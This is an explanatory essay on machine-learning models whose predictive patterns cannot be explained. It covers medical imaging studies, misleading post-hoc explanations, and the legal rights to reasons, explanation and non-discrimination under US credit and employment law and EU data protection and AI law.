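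Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the figure for race from 62 to 59 per cent on patients from another hospital and barely worsened diagnosis. Cropping did not change that figure on the original hospital's patients. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the figure for race further, to 57 per cent, but it also lowered the figure for diagnosis at the other hospital from 74 to 70 per cent.

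The problem also arises with data other than images. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A lender that removes ethnicity from its table therefore cannot assume that the remaining factors carry no information about it, and may be legally responsible for any that act as proxies.

### Predictive details that people cannot see

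Some patterns seem to make no sense because people cannot perceive them. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suspected that these changes contained real information about what cats look like, although many researchers had treated such mistakes as a malfunction.

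Researchers altered ordinary pictures slightly until a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with some dogs marked as cats. A new network trained only on this set nevertheless classified 63 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent. The invisible details must have carried over to real pictures, since the visible content of the training set was no help.

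So a pattern can be meaningless to every human observer and still hold in new data. Holding in new data rules out chance, but the experiment cannot show whether the details reflect something about cats or about how people photograph and store pictures of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the same details were of little use to networks trained without labels. That weakens the case for treating the details as general facts about cats, but it does not overturn the original result.

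### What sex differences in the retina taught doctors

The best example of researchers learning from a strange pattern comes from photographs of the back of the eye. Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's, which eye doctors cannot do. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites two large networks that ranked 93 and 97 per cent of male-female pairs correctly. Part of this ability may depend on the data source, because *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that one such model's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on data from another source.

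In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used post-hoc explanations to generate hypotheses and set aside separate images to test them. They trained a network to tell male from female eyes using 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not use differences in disease. It ranked 66 per cent of male–female pairs correctly on one set of test images and 73 per cent on another. The same kind of network did no better than guessing when trained with the "male" and "female" labels shuffled at random.

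They then examined heat maps and images altered to raise the network's predicted probability that an eye was male or female. The heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The "male" images gained thick structures resembling vessels. The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from such observations, for example that men's vessels have more branches.

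If none of the 14 hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, there would be a 51 per cent chance that at least one would pass at the usual 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Delavari and colleagues therefore tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, where nine showed a difference, and retested those nine on another 400 with a correction for multiple tests. Five differences remained significant. Men had more branches and branching points, a greater total length of vessels, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

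The differences are small. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports effect sizes between 0.19 and 0.30, so the average man and woman differ by less than a third of a standard deviation. If the measurements follow a bell curve, any one of them would correctly rank only 55 to 58 per cent of pairs of one man and one woman. Four of the five measurements describe the same network of vessels, so they are not five separate discoveries. The 400 photographs came from 297 people, and if the tests treated two photographs of one person as independent, the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

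Still, doctors could use what the researchers had found. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists chose the male eye from a pair 51.6 per cent of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs did no better. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of instruction on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards both groups scored about 66 per cent, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). Because the practice included feedback, some participants may have picked up other cues, so the five differences may not account for all of the improvement.

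The researchers say more differences remain to be found. Earlier work with a longer list of named measurements ranked 77.9 per cent of pairs correctly, far fewer than the large networks did. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements without correcting for chance. No one has yet explained why men's retinas have more branches. The research replaced an unexplained prediction with a few facts about eyes, and biologists can now look for the causes of those facts.

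### Stories that readers supply

Delavari's group took ideas from heat maps and then tested those ideas, a step readers often skip. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, calls heat maps of the retina "biologically coherent" because those from models that predict high blood pressure highlight vessels. It also notes that several studies never checked whether the highlighted areas contained medically meaningful damage.

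Later work by the same group shows how quickly an untested explanation can form. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise sex in eyes damaged by diabetes, after matching men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar. The heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the centre, and men of abnormal new vessels. They present this as a hypothesis, but someone who saw only the heat maps and the suggestion might take it for a finding. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network used, but not which features in those parts mattered.

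Experiments confirm that experts can explain away errors in this way. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a table of incomes and observed 11 data scientists studying a model trained on it. Each participant used either SHAP or the curves of an additive model. One fault replaced the true ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a spike in the model's predictions at that age. Some participants used the charts to rationalise suspicious results when the charts could have helped them find the faults. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

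Explanations can also change whether people think a model is fit for use. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They gave law students explanations that closely matched its decisions but cited more acceptable factors correlated with those traits. The students were far more willing to trust the model than when the explanation mentioned race and gender. Because the factors they saw were acceptable, they supplied an acceptable reason for the pattern, and they couldn't tell from the close match that the model relied on race and gender.

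These experiments involved small groups or artificial tasks, so they do not show how often loan officers or doctors make the same mistake. They do suggest an easy precaution. A spike at 38 is harder to rationalise for someone who has already predicted a smooth curve, so before seeing an explanation, reviewers can write down which factors they expect to matter and in which direction, and what result would make them suspect the data.

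### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Requiring an explanation of why a pattern holds may be too strict. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use ineffective or harmful treatments. London concludes that people deciding whether to use a medical AI system should care more about careful testing of its accuracy than about whether anyone can explain it.

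The history supports London on an important point, since requiring a mechanism would have kept useful drugs from patients, and accepting a plausible mechanism in place of a trial has done harm. A bank that rejected every factor it couldn't explain might likewise lose useful factors and trust bad ones that had a plausible explanation.

But the comparison with drugs supports strange factors less than it first appears to. In a randomised trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, so they can learn that it causes an improvement without knowing how. A lender that notices fewer defaults among iPhone users has only observed a correlation. This is more like noticing that people who take a certain pill are healthier, which may be because healthier people choose to take it.

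If the lender only wants to predict repayment, however, phones do not need to cause it. The right counterpart to a drug trial is a trial of the model's decisions. For a limited period, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse and see how many repay. It could also compare the losses with those from a model that leaves phones out. This would show whether using phones improves lending, and it would include people whose repayment the lender normally never observes.

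The result may not last as long as one for aspirin, whose effect on the body does not depend on what patients know about the trial. Borrowers can respond to a scoring rule, a risk that Berg and colleagues discuss. Someone who learns that a certain email provider counts against them can open another account in a minute, while buying a more expensive phone costs money. A lender relying on London's argument would therefore have to repeat the trial as phones, prices and customers change, and stop using the factor when it no longer helps.

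## The reasons owed to a person refused by an automated decision

A lender may learn from a trial that using data about applicants' phones improves its lending without learning why, but it still has to write to the people it refuses. The United States and the European Union both give those people a right to reasons, though the reasons differ in kind. Selbst and Barocas call the American kind outcome-based, because the lender names the facts that mattered in one decision, and the European kind logic-based, because the company describes the reasoning that connects the facts to the decision.

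Either kind might help someone contest a refusal, depending on what they want to contest. An applicant may believe that the lender recorded a fact wrongly, suspect a mistake in the calculation, or object to the rule itself.

### What an American credit notice contains

Congress began regulating credit records in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see their credit reports and dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, first passed in 1974, requires creditors to give refused applicants "specific reasons". Lawyers call the letter stating these reasons an adverse action notice. Congress later added a similar duty for other uses of credit reports, such as hiring.

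Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. They cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the passing score. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A sample form offers 24 reasons, including "no credit file" and "length of residence". According to Selbst and Barocas, most lenders give only reasons on the form, because the regulation protects those who use it properly.

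One purpose of the notice is to teach people how to get a better result next time. The reason "no credit file" does this well, but "length of residence" can mislead. An applicant with two years at the same address would probably take it as advice to stay put, although under the old residence table that Taylor reported, moving house would have earned 12 points at once.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows such a notice. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but they must disclose any factor that was an actual reason for the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. An American lender that scores phones therefore has to tell a refused applicant when the phone was a principal reason, but not why phones matter.

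### Eight reasons for one missing point

The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Choosing four can be awkward, as Selbst and Barocas illustrate with a hypothetical scorecard from Taylor that adds up points for eight factors. An applicant who misses the passing score by one point would have passed with one more point on any factor, so all eight are principal reasons.

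Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has 99 points and needs 100. Under the commentary, the lender can choose which factors to report by comparing the applicant either with those who only just passed or with all applicants. In either case, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group's average.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
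|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Occupation | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| Time in job | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Time at address | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Bank accounts | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Existing debts | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Other loans | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Age of car | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 99 | 101 | 115 |

The applicant did worst on time in job and housing when compared with people who just passed, but worst on bank accounts and occupation when compared with all applicants. On bank accounts and occupation, the applicant had done better than the people who just passed. The lender could accurately report either pair as the top two reasons. SHAP does not remove this choice, because it also compares the applicant with an average. A lender that averages over all applicants will get bank accounts and occupation.

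This applicant can at least act on either notice, because any improvement is enough. People who fall short for many small reasons are worse off. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of 60 facts and the lender requires 40 points. Someone with 20 points has missed out on 40 of the facts. A notice that names four of them is specific and accurate, but an applicant who put all four right would still be 16 points short.

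An applicant with 39 points has lost only 21. If the lender recorded one of those 21 facts wrongly, correcting it would get the applicant the loan. But a notice that lists four of the 21 at random will include the incorrect one less than a fifth of the time. The applicant might find the error by requesting their credit report, but only if the error came from that report. A fact that the lender collected through its own website may not be in it.

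Interactions cause a different problem. The earlier model refuses people who applied at night or used an old phone, but not those who did both. If it refuses someone who applied at night on a new phone, the lender can accurately list "time of application" and "type of phone" as reasons, since changing either would have reversed the decision. But an applicant who responded by changing both, reapplying by day on an old phone, would be refused again.

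When many weak factors act together, a ranked attribution would probably satisfy the American duty if the lender has checked that the listed factors lowered the score, which a SHAP value alone does not guarantee. The applicant can then contest a wrong fact if it is on the list, but they cannot check the calculation, and they learn too little about the rule to object to it.

### Which federal guidance is in force

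The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In 2022, it said that lenders could not excuse a vague notice by saying they did not understand their own model. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to validate them. In 2023, it said that lenders could not pick an item from the sample form unless it was the actual reason. This matters for models that use unusual factors, because the form has no item for phones or the hour of an application.

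The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the circular on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the notice did not question the content of any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

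A replacement seems to have followed. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the Bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, advising that lenders who use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. Because this is a trade magazine's account, a lender should find the circular itself before relying on it.

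The circular matters little, though, because such guidance only interprets the Act and Regulation B, and both still require the notice. The Bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the changes mainly concern discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons lenders must give.

### What European data protection law adds

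The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general, so its rules on automated decisions extend well beyond credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, put their case and contest the decision.

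Article 15 entitles people to see the data a company holds about them. For automated decisions of this kind, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about that phrase. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision, while Selbst and Julia Powles argued that it did. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

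### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her automatically and found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing this ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

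The duty fell on the scoring company even though the phone operator had refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it.

The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court held in the judgment that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complex model does not excuse the company. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result, which is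 a counterfactual explanation.

For the model that combines phones and hours, a good answer takes two sentences. The company refuses people who apply at night on a new phone or by day on an old one, and this applicant applied at night on a new phone. Changing either the hour or the phone would have reversed the decision, but changing both would not. The applicant can learn what to do from this answer, but not from the American notice.

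The scorecard with 60 facts is also manageable. The lender can explain that each fact is worth one point and that approval takes 40 points, and attach the applicant's own list. Counterfactuals alone would be much less useful, because someone with 20 points needs to change 20 of the 40 facts that went against them, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose which 20.

An ensemble of 500 trees that combines phones, hours and typing habits is much harder to describe. The company could list the data it used, report which groups of factors moved the score most, and show what the model decided for a few altered versions of the person's case, ideally with the range of inputs over which each new decision holds. But if hundreds of small joint effects decided the case, this summary would omit most of the procedure, and a full account would be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court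 rejected.

The summary may or may not be enough. If it isn't, a company would need a simpler model to automate these decisions, or it could put a person with real discretion in charge, which would take the decisions outside Article 22.

A European who is refused can find a factual error more easily than an American can, because Article 15 covers all the personal data the company holds about them, not just the facts behind four reasons. If the company relied on a contract or consent, the applicant can also require a human to review the case. But the Court's answer does not require the company to say why phones predict repayment, so an applicant who objects to the use of phones will learn exactly how the company used them but not whether it has a good reason to.

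### When the company says the model is secret

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that it had trade secrets to protect. The Court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

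An applicant cannot verify a SHAP value or a counterfactual for a complicated model, but this arrangement could also allow an authority that obtained the model and the applicant's data to rerun the case and test changes that the company had not mentioned. Authorities are unlikely to have enough technical staff or time to check every refused phone contract this way.

### A further right under the AI Act

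The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, they can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

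Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision with a computer's help. It therefore covers loan officers who decide using a score, as happens with most credit decisions at the banks that European supervisors interviewed. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people refused by a fully automated system would normally have to use the GDPR. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article will probably have limited practical impact for this reason, and because the right covers only high-risk systems.

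To comply, a bank might say that the model scored the applicant at 586, that the officer normally refuses anyone below 600, and that late payments and credit use lowered the score most. This would show the applicant whether the officer had considered anything besides the score. If 40 facts each lowered the score by one point, the decision would have no main elements in the ordinary sense. An honest bank would have to say so and list all 40, because naming a few as the main ones would be misleading.

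Article 86 does not itself give people a right to have a human reconsider the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to connect Article 86 to the separate right to complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that an explanation should contain enough for someone to recognise a possible breach, such as a lack of human oversight. It also wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they think they owe no explanation. These are proposals for official guidelines and are not in the Act's text.

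### Whether Article 86 was postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives.

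For now, the right may not help anyone in practice. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. While the postponement was still a proposal, national officials asked how it would affect Article 86. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) answered that no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 could apply earlier without any practical effect. The final law postpones the same provision, so the Commission's reasoning still holds.

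The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and an applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III". That argument seems weak, because the annex describes these systems as the high-risk systems referred to in Article 6(2).

Under the amended regulation, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use in December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that introduced a scoring model in 2026 and never substantially redesigned it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. These dates do not affect the GDPR, so the judgment about the phone contract already applies to automated refusals.

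### Scores that teachers could not check

A person can receive an explanation and still have no way to check whether the decision was correct. This happened to teachers in Houston, whose school district rated them with a value-added model and used the scores as grounds for dismissal. Such a model compares pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results, and attributes the difference to the teacher. The software company SAS ran the district's model and kept its code secret.

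The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether the district had respected due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Due process entitles a public employee facing dismissal to enough detail about the cause to show any error in it. The teachers had their scores and a general account of the method, but not the data and code needed to recompute them. Their expert tried to reproduce the scores but could not, and the district did not verify them.

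The court pointed out that a score could be wrong because of a typing error or a fault in the code. Correcting it would also be difficult, because the model scored teachers relative to each other, so changing one score could change everyone else's. The court allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to verify.

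The same court rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, because the district could reasonably believe the model measured something about teaching, even if imperfectly. The rule could therefore be rational enough for the Constitution even if the procedure for applying it was unfair.

The teachers needed the data, the code and the means to run it again, which no attribution or counterfactual would have given them. With these, a teacher could check her score even if it depended on many weak factors acting together, because a computer can recompute a thousand small effects as easily as one. She could then prove a miscalculation, but not that the model's predictions for her pupils were unreasonable. The court thought the proper remedy was to stop using the scores for these decisions, and did not propose to make SAS publish its secrets.

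This protection applies only to decisions by government bodies, so someone refused a loan by a private American lender cannot use it. They get the notice, which gives about four reasons, but they have no general right to have anyone rerun the model.

### Whether the law should require explanations at all

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) challenge the growing agreement that the law should require explainable AI. One proposal they criticize is a Canadian bill, now lapsed, that would have entitled people to the "reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction. They argue that a post-hoc explanation cannot provide what such a law promises.

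Babic and Cohen object first that post-hoc explanations are not unique. If several different explanations fit the same decision, the applicant cannot rely on any of them to decide what to do next. Second, they call these methods "insincere-by-design". People who give sincere reasons report what moved them, but a post-hoc method builds an account of a decision that another system has already made. Third, the explanation comes after the fact, so it cannot show whether anyone deserves blame for how the decision was made.

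American administrative law gives them some support. A court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, even if the agency's lawyers later think of a better argument. On this view, a lender that generates reasons after refusing someone is behaving like those lawyers.

Babic and Cohen prefer readable models where they are appropriate. They accept that these models will sometimes be less accurate, and think society should face that trade-off openly instead of pretending that post-hoc explanations avoid it.

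Much of the evidence supports their criticism of attributions. The invented applicant with 99 points could have received two accurate notices with different main reasons. But the model in that example was a simple scorecard, so readable models don't produce a unique explanation either. Although the scorecard fixes the points, the lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

The objections have less force against an explanation that comes from rerunning the model. Sincerity matters in people because they can hide their motives. A lender that has kept the model and the applicant's data can test whether a different phone would have changed the decision, and the answer is as reliable a month later as on the day of the refusal. It shows what the model that refused the applicant does when one fact is changed, so it is not an invented justification.

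Having several valid explanations for one decision is also less of a problem with counterfactuals. If either paying off a debt or asking for a smaller loan would have reversed a refusal, an applicant is better off knowing both, because they can choose the one they can manage. What people need to know depends on what they are entitled to do about the decision. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that people need to see the errors if they have a right to correct them, and the factors used in the decision if they have a right against discrimination.

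A duty to explain can also influence which model a lender chooses. If the law requires accurate reasons and a lender cannot extract them from its ensemble, the lender has to use a simpler model. Legislators would then get more readable models without having to define readability. This works only if someone checks the reasons against the model, since a lender that expects no inspection can give merely plausible reasons at little risk.

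This reply does not answer the objection about blame. Rerunning the model shows which facts changed the result, but neither rerunning it nor making it readable shows whether the lender was entitled to rely on those facts. If Taylor's lender had printed its residence table on every refusal, an applicant with two years at the same address would have known exactly where they lost the 12 points, but would still have had no way to argue that they should have received them.

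## Who must justify a pattern that nobody can explain

An applicant who understands a rule and thinks it unfair needs a way to make the lender or employer defend it. American law offers one if the rule shuts out a legally protected group. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) is written as the judgment of an imaginary court in a case where the employer could show that its model worked but not why. The case involves the talking animals of the film *Zootopia*, but the court applies real American employment law.

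### Four police officers

The police department in the case rates its officers with an index based on solved cases, supervisors' evaluations, civilians' complaints and an exam. The court accepts this index as a fair measure of performance. To predict how applicants would rate after five years, the department deleted species and other protected traits from its personnel files and trained a model on the thousands of facts that remained, including officers' snack preferences, home addresses and favourite pop songs. Before it used the model, the department hired herbivores roughly in proportion to their share of applicants. Once it began hiring only applicants who scored at least 120, almost all its hires were carnivores.

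Both sides agree that four officers represent the training data.

| Officer | Diet | Job rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average. The two officers who scored 100 have an average rating of 100, and the two who scored 150 have an average rating of 150. Across all four, score and rating correlate at 0.45. But the score correlates perfectly with diet, so anyone who knew only what the officers ate could predict their ratings equally well. Amy and Charles get the same score, and a cutoff of 120 accepts Bert but rejects Charles, whose rating is 50 points higher than Bert's.

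The thousands of facts may measure abilities that police work requires and that carnivores have more often, or they may together reconstruct the deleted species column. Home address alone could reveal species, because the city's predators and prey tend to live in different districts. The model would be equally accurate in both cases, and nobody in the case can tell which explanation is true.

The court rules against the department but gives it another chance. Once applicants show that a model disadvantages a protected group, the employer has to show that the scores explain job performance rather than merely correlate with it. The department could produce evidence of how the most heavily weighted factors relate to police work. A favourite song might qualify if studies showed that fast music makes officers exercise more and that this helps them catch suspects. The court prefers such causal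 explanations but does not absolutely require them.

Grimmelmann and Westreich put the burden on the employer because it has the data and the model, and can close the gap "either by mining less or by explaining more". An employer may keep its model secret, but then it cannot use the model's accuracy as a defence. The duty applies whether or not the employer knows that its model relies on species, since a duty that depended on knowledge would discourage employers from checking.

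A statistical test could settle part of the question without a causal explanation. If a model measures ability, it should also predict ratings among herbivores alone. The department's model fails because it gives Amy and Charles the same score. Suppose another model gave Amy 75, Bert and Charles 125 each, and Denise 175. It would rank the officers within each diet correctly, and its scores would correlate with ratings at 0.95. But Charles would score no higher than Bert, despite his better rating. Averaging each animal's own rating with the average rating for its diet would produce these scores. A model can therefore pass the test within each group and still lower herbivores' scores because of their diet, which is a good reason to ask what its factors measure.

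### Disparate impact in 2026

The legal doctrine behind the case is disparate impact. A practice that excludes a much larger share of one race or sex can be illegal even if the employer did not intend that effect. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the doctrine dates to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

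According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an applicant bringing a claim first identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

Grimmelmann and Westreich wrote their case in reply to a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. By their account, Barocas and Selbst think the department would win under current doctrine, because a significant correlation with a fair measure of performance is enough to show business necessity. The herbivores would then have to improve on a model they did not build and do not understand. Barocas and Selbst would like a different result, but they think correcting the model would require deliberately rebalancing between groups, which the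 Supreme Court condemned as intentional discrimination in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, a city had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results.

*Ricci* is less clearly an obstacle if an employer compares several models before it scores anyone, since no applicant then loses a result they have already earned. A pending Supreme Court case could affect how safe this is for public bodies. The Court will consider what parents must prove when they claim that a school district chose neutral admissions criteria to change the racial mix (Walsh, 2026, *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?*).

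The federal government has meanwhile moved further towards employers' side. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's announcement, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The office treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). The fictional department would probably win on this view, because its model is useful and nobody meant to exclude herbivores.

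In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She thinks the legal test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires. The department could not say whether its model meets that test, even though the model predicts ratings.

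Ogletree Deakins points out that the June opinion is only the executive branch's position, and that no agency can repeal the statute. But applicants can expect little help from the EEOC. In September 2025 it reportedly told its staff to close all disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are the Litigation Risks*. It also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines on validating hiring tests, and National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026. Those guidelines accept a statistically significant correlation as proof that a test is valid, but Grimmelmann and Westreich's court does not.

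Private lawsuits continue, including *Mobley v. Workday*, brought by a Black man over forty who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time. The court let him sue Workday itself (Mondaq, *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers*). In June 2026 it allowed most of the challenged claims to proceed (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*), but it has not decided whether the software discriminates. In two other cases, employers won before any court had decided whether they used AI at all (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026, *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*).

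Credit applicants have lost more protection. The July 2026 changes to Regulation B removed disparate impact from the federal rules on equal credit. The official commentary, as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, now covers neutral factors only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming a protected group. This rewards the ignorance that Grimmelmann and Westreich wanted to discourage, because a lender that doesn't know why phones predict repayment can hardly have chosen them as a stand-in for race.

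Two lawsuits challenge the change. The plaintiffs in the first include a software company that helps lenders find and reduce bias in their models. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced the second on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

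The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, though it required a strong causal link between the policy and the disparity, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains. The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to delete its own rules on such claims, but the Court's decision would still stand. State laws also remain in force. Mondaq's *DOJ Concludes The EEOC’s “Disparate Impact” Framework Unconstitutional* gives Illinois and New York as examples of states that have written disparate impact into their employment laws.

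### Who has to look for a fairer model

Many models can be about equally accurate, so an employer can often find one that excludes fewer people from a protected group. Title VII gives employers a reason to look, because an applicant who identifies such a model can win a case. But the law requires the applicant to find the model, and the applicant normally has to sue to get the data and needs an expert to analyze them.

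The Office of Legal Counsel would make this harder by requiring the alternative to be equally effective, considering costs and other burdens. Suppose the employer's model is wrong about 10 of every 100 applicants, and another model is wrong about 11 but halves the racial gap in hiring. On the office's reading, the applicant would probably lose because of that one extra mistake.

The June opinion may also discourage employers from testing their models for unintentional bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing. An employer that stops will not learn whether its model has a disparate impact or whether a fairer one exists.

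### People who share no protected trait

Anti-discrimination law cannot help people if the group a model disadvantages matches no protected trait. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) calls these algorithmic groups. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others consist of people with similar mouse movements or web traffic and match no category that has a name.

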